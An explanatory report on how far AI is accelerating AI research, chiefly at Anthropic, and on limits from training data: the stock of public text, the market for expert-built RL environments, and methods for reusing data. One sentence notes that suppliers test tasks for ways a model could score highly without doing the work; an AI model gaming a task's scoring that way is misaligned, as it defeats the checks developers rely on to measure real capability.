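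Code output offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One reason for caution is that Anthropic itself judged that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

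A more recent objection concerns the computing power for experiments, which Cotra's calculation holds to its old growth path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become several times faster would have a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt,

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

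Under this formula, tripling the speed of software progress requires a 7.4-fold boost to labour if research compute stays on its old path, but only a threefold boost if compute also triples. In the second case, the added compute accounts for nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, rather than METR's 80%. METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because experiments use a different part of the budget. Anthropic has not disclosed how much it expanded that part.

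### How much of the work the models do

The companies also publish measures of how much research work AI does, but these don't show how much faster the work goes. Anthropic rates Claude's role in its research tasks, and says it uses its own models to do so. In September it reported that the share of tasks Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Models at least collaborated on more than 90% of tasks, according to the futurist Ramez Naam in a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion. A chart of the ratings shows no task that AI completed autonomously.

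OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days' length while people direct it. Human direction matters a great deal. Naam reports that OpenAI's models, without human help, succeeded only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and that over the first seven months of 2026 they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes.

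Tasks that Claude leads are hard to compare with tasks that an intern finishes under direction, because neither definition specifies how much the human contributes. A supervisor who corrects one bad decision in a week-long project may have done the most valuable part of it. The self-improvement loop depends on how much more research gets done, and a model that leads a quarter of the tasks could increase research output by more or less than a quarter.

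### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In September, before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues published a rough calibration of how much AI must improve AI research for acceleration to sustain itself. By their calculation, this happens only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold for now.

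According to a conversion that Naam takes from Epoch, five points on the index correspond to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete, measured in the time a person would need. At 15% per point, research productivity would have to double each time the time horizon doubles. The gain so far, at 9% per point, has been 54% per doubling.

Both numbers are uncertain. The 9% depends on self-reports of the kind METR distrusts, and it averages over a period in which the return was probably rising, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. The 15% is calculated from two other quantities, the return to research and the effect of better algorithms on capability, so an error in either directly affects the result.

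The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of efficiency growth for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. If a calculation using the lower estimate gave a threshold of 15%, using the higher one and changing nothing else would reduce the threshold to about 8%, just under the estimated 9%. The growth rate of research effort is at least as uncertain, because no company has published how much computing power it uses to run models for research, and attempts to measure how well labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the loop is near the threshold than that it is below it.

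Naam expects very fast progress but argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a gap of less than twofold. He bases this partly on the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and in real research. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80% of software tasks that take people three hours, and Naam estimates from index scores that the equivalent task length is about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and eleven for GPT-6 Astra. The comparable figure for research tasks inside OpenAI was 15 minutes, a sixteenth of the four-hour estimate. Naam grants that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

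This is good evidence that models can't yet run a research programme alone. It is weaker evidence of how strong the self-improvement loop is, because AI also contributes to the loop by assisting people, and METR was told that this assistance accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's flat success rate is also ambiguous, because staff may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would keep the rate steady while the amount of useful work rose. Naam's host on the blog calls himself agnostic and notes that the case rests on many assumptions.

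Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential because of the way AI companies work, an argument that does not depend on a calibration. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's average prediction error, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training (everything after pre-training) lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He remembers similar hopes for AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of neural networks while he was a doctoral student, but it never changed his job.

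Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents help much more than a few. A researcher can direct three or four, some people can direct thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

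If agents speed up 80% of the work, the total speedup can't exceed fivefold, however fast the agents are. Cotra's tenfold boost to labour is possible only if less than a tenth of a researcher's former workload still runs at its old speed. If judgement, supervision and meetings fill more than that tenth, either her estimate is too high or something besides labour is driving progress. The third friction on his list is competition inside companies for money and chips, which he considers minor.

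Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, as companies used agents to collect the easy gains, but that progress would not take off. METR's result, one year at double the pace, fits that forecast as well as it fits the start of an explosion. It is stronger evidence against forecasts of little change. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. A second rise in the rate, after the easy gains from coding agents have run out, would be evidence against Lambert's forecast. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, and it considers a further acceleration a significant risk.

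### What the figures reveal about data

METR looked for a data shortage and saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has no confidence in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis. The finding covers only shortages severe enough to prevent progress. A shortage that held progress to twice the old rate, when it would otherwise have been three times, could go unnoticed because nobody can compare Anthropic with a version of itself that has unlimited data.

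Anthropic's index consists of tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest tasks to produce training data for. A company could double its pace on them while progressing at its usual rate in fields where it lacks examples. METR was unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-specified work.

In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues count only human researchers, the computing power that runs their AI assistants, and the computing power for experiments as research effort, which leaves out spending on data. If estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains from better data, the calibration attributes those gains to research. It would then overstate the return to research, and the true threshold would be above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of research budgets spent on data among the biggest unknowns, and ask AI companies to publish it.

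Anthropic has chosen not to disclose exactly what is driving its speed-up. McCandlish wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Better use of old data and larger purchases of new data may each be part of it. Benchmark scores could rise as much at a company that doubled its orders of expert-built training tasks as at one that learned to get twice as much from the tasks it already owned.

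## How much data humans supply, and how fast the supply grows

Anthropic keeps its data purchases private, but outsiders can estimate much of the data humans supply. Researchers have measured the text on the public web and compared it with the training sets that some developers disclose. Evidence about data that people make to order, such as demonstrations, grades and RL environments, comes from suppliers' revenue and interviews with people in the industry. Public text probably grows by no more than 10% a year. Spending on made-to-order data is growing many times faster, from a much smaller base.

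### Why larger models needed more text

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on a lot of it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a developer gets the most capable model from that computing power by using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. People call this rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model the team trained to test it.

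Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens needs $C = 6ND$ operations. Setting $N = D/20$ gives the amount of text that a given amount of compute calls for:

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A hundred times as much compute requires ten times as much text, so companies had to keep multiplying the amount of text they used as they increased their compute.

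Many developers now use far more text than the rule recommends. The rule accounts only for the cost of training, but a company with many users also pays for every answer, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Training a smaller model on more text, known as "overtraining", can therefore save money overall. For example, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on roughly ten times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*). With compute held fixed, a fivefold rise in tokens per parameter means about 2.2 times as much text, because the model is also smaller.

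DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. By the six-operations estimate, training took about $10^{25}$ operations, for which the Chinchilla rule would recommend less than 6 trillion tokens. The comparison is loose, because Hoffmann and colleagues worked with models that use every parameter on every token. If all of its parameters are counted, V4-Pro was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to what the rule recommends.

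### The stock of public text

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimate the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, though the figure could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying the number of pages by the bytes per page and dividing by the bytes per token gives about 440 trillion tokens. When they simulated the uncertainty in each number, the median was 510 trillion.

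Much of this text is of little use for training. Experiments comparing models trained on filtered web text suggest that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without losing much performance. However, a model can benefit from training on the same text several times, which raises the effective stock to three to five times its actual size. Middle values from both ranges give about 100 trillion usable tokens and an effective stock of 300 to 400 trillion. The headline figure therefore already counts repeated training, and the amount of distinct text is much smaller.

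As a check, they also estimated how much text people produce. Internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion, but this includes social media posts and private messages that search engines can't reach. Developers would have trouble using these because of privacy law, because much of the material is low quality, and because competing companies own it. Even if they could use all of it, the extra text would delay the date when training sets grow as large as the stock by only about a year and a half.

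The growth of the stock is harder to estimate than its size. The amount of text on an average page and the number of internet users have each been growing by 2% to 4% a year. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, although new pages must be replacing those that disappear. Villalobos and colleagues estimated growth at 0% to 10% a year. Human text may be growing more slowly than that now, since some new pages are written by machines. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced pages before training.

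Hiring writers would not help much. If ten million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours every day, they would produce about 70 trillion words a year, which is comparable to the text in Common Crawl. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, and much of what they wrote at that speed would presumably be of poor quality.

The estimate has already changed a great deal. In 2022 the same group predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They had assumed that about half of such text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and the finding about repeated reading raised it another two to five times. Both revisions came from better use of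 existing text, and a third could too, so the upper end of the interval should be taken seriously.

### When training sets would reach the stock

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the training sets of about 80 language models and found that they had grown 2.4-fold a year. They made a second projection from the expected growth of computing power, using the Chinchilla rule, and weighted the two projections equally. Their median estimate was that models would be trained on the full stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring that date forward to 2027, and by a factor of a hundred to 2025.

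Training sets disclosed in 2026 are much smaller than the stock. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens, and the American company Arcee AI used 17 trillion for its model Trinity Large (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Two models with a focus on Korean used less. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion, including model-written text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well use more, but leading developers often don't publish the figure. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer from GPT-4's estimated training compute that its training set was about 13 trillion tokens.

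If $S$ is the effective stock, $D$ the current training set and $g$ the factor by which training sets grow each year, the time until they meet is

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln g}$$

A stock of 300 trillion tokens, DeepSeek's 33 trillion and the historical growth factor of 2.4 a year give $2.21/0.88$, or about 2.5 years from mid-2026. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of the interval and for two other growth rates. The highest rate, 250% a year (a factor of 3.5), comes from the investment firm BOND, which cites Epoch data up to May 2025. The lowest is roughly the annual growth rate between Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and DeepSeek's 33 trillion two years later.

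| Effective stock (tokens) | Sets grow 1.5-fold a year | Sets grow 2.4-fold a year | Sets grow 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | early 2029 | autumn 2027 | spring 2027 |
| 300 trillion | late 2031 | end of 2028 | spring 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | late 2034 | spring 2030 | early 2029 |

Errors in the current size have a fairly small effect on the date. If a company has secretly trained on twice as much text as DeepSeek, the date comes less than ten months sooner at the historical growth rate. Differences in how developers count tokens matter even less. Motif's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, puts more text into each token, so Motif's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion by other common methods. A correction of that size moves the date by two or three months. Growth of the stock, at 5% a year, delays the date by about two months in the central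 case.

The growth rate matters much more, and there is good reason to doubt that 2.4-fold annual growth can continue. Under the Chinchilla rule, text grows with the square root of compute, so that pace would require nearly six times as much training compute every year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If compute in the largest training runs grew at the same rate, balanced training would need about 1.6 times as much text each year, which is close to the slowest column in the table. Companies could still increase the amount of text faster by putting a larger share of their chips into one run or by overtraining more. But some are moving compute to reinforcement learning, which needs hardly any new web text. On balance, a date in the early 2030s looks at least as likely as 2028.

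After that date, developers could still make progress by adding parameters while keeping the amount of text fixed. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could match the gains from scaling parameters and text together with up to a hundred times more compute, after which performance would level off. They expected new techniques to arrive by then, partly because a shortage of text would attract funding to develop them.

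### The market for data made to order

Copying a web page costs almost nothing, but a demonstration by a surgeon or a tax lawyer takes hours of their time. Human data used to be cheap. Scale AI, one of the older suppliers, reports totals of 15 billion human decisions and $1 billion paid to contributors, or about seven cents per decision if the two figures cover the same work. A single task for reinforcement learning now often costs several hundred dollars or more.

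The type of work has changed along with the price. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that, according to Scale's head of product for agents, more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

The best growth figures are for Mercor, another large supplier, which began as a hiring platform and now pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to grade model output and write training material. The Information obtained a financial document that puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, with about 91% coming from developers of foundation models. A Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, puts year-on-year growth at 70%, which is possible only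 if revenue fell sharply during 2025. If it didn't fall, Mercor took in less than $307 million in the first half of 2025, and its revenue at least doubled in a year.

In June Mercor was earning revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year, double the rate of four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. The company expects to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year, which would slow its growth to about a doubling per year. Mercor is probably growing faster than the whole market, since SemiAnalysis reports that other suppliers took over business Scale AI lost after Meta invested in it.

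The buyers reveal less about their spending. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments within a year. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, compare this with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The difference in the two companies' size is too small to explain the gap. Transformer likewise finds that AI companies spend billions a year on external data and tens of billions on compute.

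Purchases are only part of what data costs, because companies also use their own staff and chips to produce it. According to Transformer, some people guess that about 20% of compute goes into generating data, which would mean billions of dollars at each large company. No developer has published a figure that would confirm or refute this guess.

Chinese companies buy from the same suppliers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identifies at least nine American firms that sell to them and puts the sales at roughly $500 million. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces the figure to Forbes and notes that it is what six Chinese companies pay each year for all data-labelling work, not just RL environments. A firm can sell extra copies of an environment at almost no cost, so the same hours of expert work can train several companies' models. A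 buyer that wants exclusive use of an environment pays four or five times as much.

### How an environment is built

In ChinaTalk's example, a developer wants a model to make better slides, so a supplier first builds a working copy of PowerPoint for the model to practise in. The supplier then hires people who make slides for a living, such as consultants and designers, to write down what separates a good deck from a bad one. Their criteria become a scoring guide, or rubric, and experts may also grade sample decks to test it. For programming environments, suppliers buy companies' code archives, which record old bugs and the engineers' fixes. The model gets the code with the bug still in it, and the supplier already has a fix that works.

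A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis. Several hundred copies would cost less than a thousandth of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute. An accurate copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, one person told Barber and Denain, but a single copy may support hundreds of tasks.

The tasks need more expert attention. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though an unusually complex software task can cost $20,000. If Anthropic spent its $1 billion entirely on tasks at the usual price, it could buy 500,000 to 5 million. Buyers often want the current model to succeed at a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, and may drop the task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Suppliers also test tasks over many rounds to find ways a model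 could get a high score without doing the work.

Many of these tasks become too easy as models improve, whereas a web page about the French Revolution is about as useful for training the next model as it was for the last one. A company whose models improve quickly therefore has to replace part of its task collection before it can enlarge it, and the replacements are harder to write. Faster self-improvement would make tasks obsolete sooner.

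The price of each task may have to rise as well. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what a developer spends on compute for each task. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at a task and produces 500,000 tokens in each. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4, that comes to $480 for one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. They argue that it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task and then spend $2,400 on compute to train on it. In August 2025 they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and that suppliers would need full-time specialists working for months rather than crowds of low-paid contractors.

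The argument assumes that compute can't make up for poor data, as in the CES example with a negative exponent. Its estimate of compute cost is probably too high, since the price customers pay for tokens includes a profit margin. The argument also comes from people at Mechanize, which builds RL environments and would gain from higher prices. The usual prices that people later reported to Barber and Denain were lower than predicted. But they were still between a twelfth and five-sixths of the estimated compute cost, which would be hard to explain if cheap tasks worked just as well.

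### Where expert labour runs short

People in the industry disagree about whether experts are scarce. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. For example, contractors may secretly have a language model do the job. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs sees a shortage of specialists in attacking AI systems, and he warned Transformer about expanding too fast: "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

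Both could be right, because the number of qualified people differs so much between fields. Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business. At an assumed $100 an hour, $4 million would buy 40,000 hours of work, or 5,000 people working full time. Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Many have probably only registered, but the company is clearly not running out of professionals in general. It could still run out of people who know how to attack a language model or keep a giant computing cluster running.

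Mercor's accounts are also weak evidence that experts in general are not getting scarcer. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% last year to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, 茄子 reports. Most of the direct costs are payments to contractors, so the rise suggests that experts' share of the revenue has shrunk. If they were getting scarcer, one would expect their share to grow. The evidence is weak because Mercor may have changed the mix of work it sells. It has also automated some of its own operations. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Brendan Foody, as saying that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries.

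Spending on data, at least at Mercor, is therefore growing about as fast as computing power. Both are roughly doubling each year or growing somewhat faster. For work that many professionals can do, the market fits Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that the supply of new data rises in proportion to revenue. When the price per task also rises, the number of tasks grows more slowly than spending. If spending doubles in a year while the price of a task rises by half, a company gets only a third more tasks.

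Developers can also reduce how much human work they need. DeepSeek used to train a separate reward model on large numbers of human grades. For V4, it had the model grade its own answers to hard-to-check tasks against a rubric, and *DeepSeek-V4* claims that this improved performance with minimal human annotation. If other companies can do the same, they may need fewer people for ordinary grading and more who can write good rubrics.

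A shortage of public text is still only a forecast, and its timing depends on a growth rate that may already have slowed. Developers and suppliers already face a shortage of good tasks, which shows up as delays, rejected work and high prices for the rarest skills. That shortage has not stopped progress, and METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a lack of data would do so within 12 months. Most of the people who describe the shortage also sell ways to fix it. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to build scientific datasets, expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data collection in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. That figure is a guess, and he has a stake in it. Independently of the figure, he argues that existing datasets barely cover most economically valuable skills, and that much of this work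 is hard to turn into a task with a score.

For AI research itself, the scarce experts already work at the companies that need them. Barber and Denain list this as one reason developers have begun to build more environments themselves, along with lower costs and secrecy. But a researcher who spends a week turning her knowledge into training tasks loses a week of the research those tasks are supposed to speed up.

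## Getting more from the same human data

A company that can't obtain more human data can try to get more from the data it has. The simplest method is to train on the same text several times. Other methods use more computing power per token or change how the model learns.

### Training on the same text again

Until a few years ago, most developers of large language models trained on each page only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much models gain from further passes through the same text. They trained more than 400 models and compared those that repeated a small collection with those that used the same computing power on fresh text. They judged the models by loss, the average error in predicting text held back from training. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion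 tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that made one pass over 178 billion different tokens.

Later passes add less. Muennighoff and colleagues described the decline with the formula

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $D'$ is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. The constant $R^{*}$ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and they estimated it at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the distinct text, sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of usable web text already allows for repetition, so this result does not push back their dates.

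Under this formula, an extra pass can never do harm. In practice it can, because a model eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty for repetition. In its simplest version, the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters is

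$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The first three terms are the error that no model can avoid, the error from too few parameters, and the error from too little training. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which rises with the number of repeats and model size and falls as the amount of distinct text grows.

For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the best choice under the 2023 formula is a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the data, while under a fuller version of the new formula it is one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model predicted new text better.

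The number of useful passes therefore depends on the model. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a second pass over web text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew along with the model, the best number stayed at about 4. If AI companies keep training larger models on a fixed collection of text, they should expect fewer useful passes with each larger model.

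Code can usefully be repeated fewer times in training than prose, because it is more predictable. In one set of experiments, twelve passes over ordinary web text still produced a better model than a single pass, but twelve passes over code from GitHub produced a worse one. About three passes worked best for code. This matters for self-improvement because code is among the most useful data for automating AI research.

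Researchers disagree about how much repeated text is worth to a model trained on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, as many commercial models are. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, conclude that it is worth less to such models. By their extrapolation, four passes are the right number only for models with about 3 billion parameters trained roughly according to the rule. Chai and Xiong find that repeated text keeps its value longer when there is more training per parameter. They suspect that Qin and colleagues erred by inferring the value from a fitted formula, which turns a small error in loss into a large error in the estimated value. This is plausible, but neither group trained a model with more than about 2 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion.

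### Using more computing power on a fixed collection

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. Most of their experiments used only 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, both extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually made the models worse.

Much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising, fixed this. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, larger models kept improving. A second gain came from ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Models that start from different random settings pick up different patterns in the same text, so their average prediction is better than any single model's.

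Kim and colleagues calculated that the ordinary recipe, even with repetition, would need 3.75 times as much text to do as well as five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Their headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to an infinite number of infinitely large models. Running a whole ensemble for every answer takes a lot of compute, but most of that can be avoided by distillation, in which one model trains on another's output. A single model trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

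Kim and colleagues also tried a more practical case, training an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but that is probably too high because the 73-billion-token model used the original training settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone had raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so better settings might have helped with 73 billion too.

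Later work reports larger savings on even less text. The company Q Labs runs a contest called Slowrun for training the best model on 100 million tokens. In *q0*, Q Labs researchers Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved many versions of a model during training, taught each new version partly from the one before, and combined their predictions. They report a 12.9-fold saving compared with the contest's baseline. An ordinary ensemble had already achieved about tenfold in the same contest. The 12.9-fold and 3.75-fold savings can't be compared directly because their baselines differ.

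Researchers have also found smaller gains by changing details of training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random parts of the input during training and estimate that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The idea comes from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked text instead of always predicting the next token. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and it overtook a standard model trained on the same code. They argue that adding noise to a standard model's input can't close the gap. But *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that random masking gave a standard model almost the same benefit. If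 so, developers would not need to change the type of model.

Past recipes also had a limit beyond which more compute made the result worse. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) removed that limit over the range they studied by adjusting weight decay and the learning rate to the size of each run and by adding ensemble members. With 100 million tokens, their loss was still falling at ten times the compute at which an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss.

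These methods use compute very inefficiently. The longest run by Mandal and colleagues made 960 passes over 100 million tokens with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. That takes about $10^{21}$ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, more than 300,000 times what the Chinchilla rule gives for that many tokens. Leading companies have far less compute relative to web text. The rule gives about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations for DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, some thirty times what V4-Pro used.

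Repeating data could also take too long. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that repetition works best with small batches, where the model updates its parameters after seeing relatively little text. Using small batches, regrouping the documents on every pass and making some changes to the model's token tables raised the number of useful passes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 8 to 32. But the updates have to happen one after another, so adding chips does little to speed them up. Min extrapolates, only as an illustration, that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens could take more than 20 years to get the full benefit. Developers can finish much sooner if they accept a somewhat worse result.

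If a fivefold saving in data held for the largest models, training sets would reach the size of the stock of public text just under two years later at the historical growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, or about three and a half years later at 1.6-fold a year. This delay would happen only once unless researchers kept finding new savings. The methods look more useful for small, expensive collections, such as expert demonstrations or records from a specialised field, where a company can use thousands of times the usual compute on each token.

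### Did past progress save data or improve it?

Forecasts of whether a self-improving AI could keep finding such savings depend partly on where past gains came from. Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. That figure includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

Beren Millidge, whose argument the review sets out, thinks that better data accounts for most of the progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often model-written text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars a year on data if it contributed little. Distillation shows how much the training material can matter. The early distilled model DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's performance with only 3% of the larger model's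 training compute. That 3% doesn't include training the larger model itself, so distillation makes it easier to match existing capabilities but offers less insight into how to exceed them.

The designs of the models also make Millidge's view plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Epoch AI doubts that the design changes between them explain so large a gain.

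The statistical evidence for the opposite view, that most progress came from algorithms that save data, is weak. Researchers can fit a formula to many past models to estimate whether newer ones make better use of their parameters or of their tokens. Epoch AI's reviewer took part in one such analysis, which attributed most of the gain to better use of tokens, but small changes in the fitting method sometimes reversed the result. Even a firm result would not show that algorithms were responsible, because a model trained on better text also needs fewer tokens, and this method can't separate the two effects.

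A third explanation is that a few old ideas became more valuable as training runs grew. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer designs, including the transformer and the LSTM it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Most other changes they tested gave a small benefit that did not depend on scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) had instead treated the transformer as roughly a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of nine years' progress on a logarithmic scale.

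If the trend continued up to the largest training runs of 2025, the transformer and the switch to the Chinchilla rule would account for most of the total gain. The switch made models more efficient by giving them more text for each parameter. It required more data, so developers with a fixed collection could not repeat that gain. But Gundlach and colleagues experimented at no more than about $10^{18}$ operations, and the largest runs in question used a hundred thousand times as many.

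A widely discussed online post cited this work as evidence for Millidge's claim, but its author later added a correction saying he had misread the results. The paper attributes a gain of roughly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 to specific algorithms, out of an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Better data could explain part of the remaining factor of three, but so could better tokenizers or many small inventions. The paper doesn't refute Millidge either, because it measures how well models predict a fixed kind of text, and better data might mainly improve their performance on practical tasks.

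Epoch AI concludes that data and scale both played an important part. Evidence from the past year points more to data, because capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic is consistent with this, but better algorithms could also explain it.

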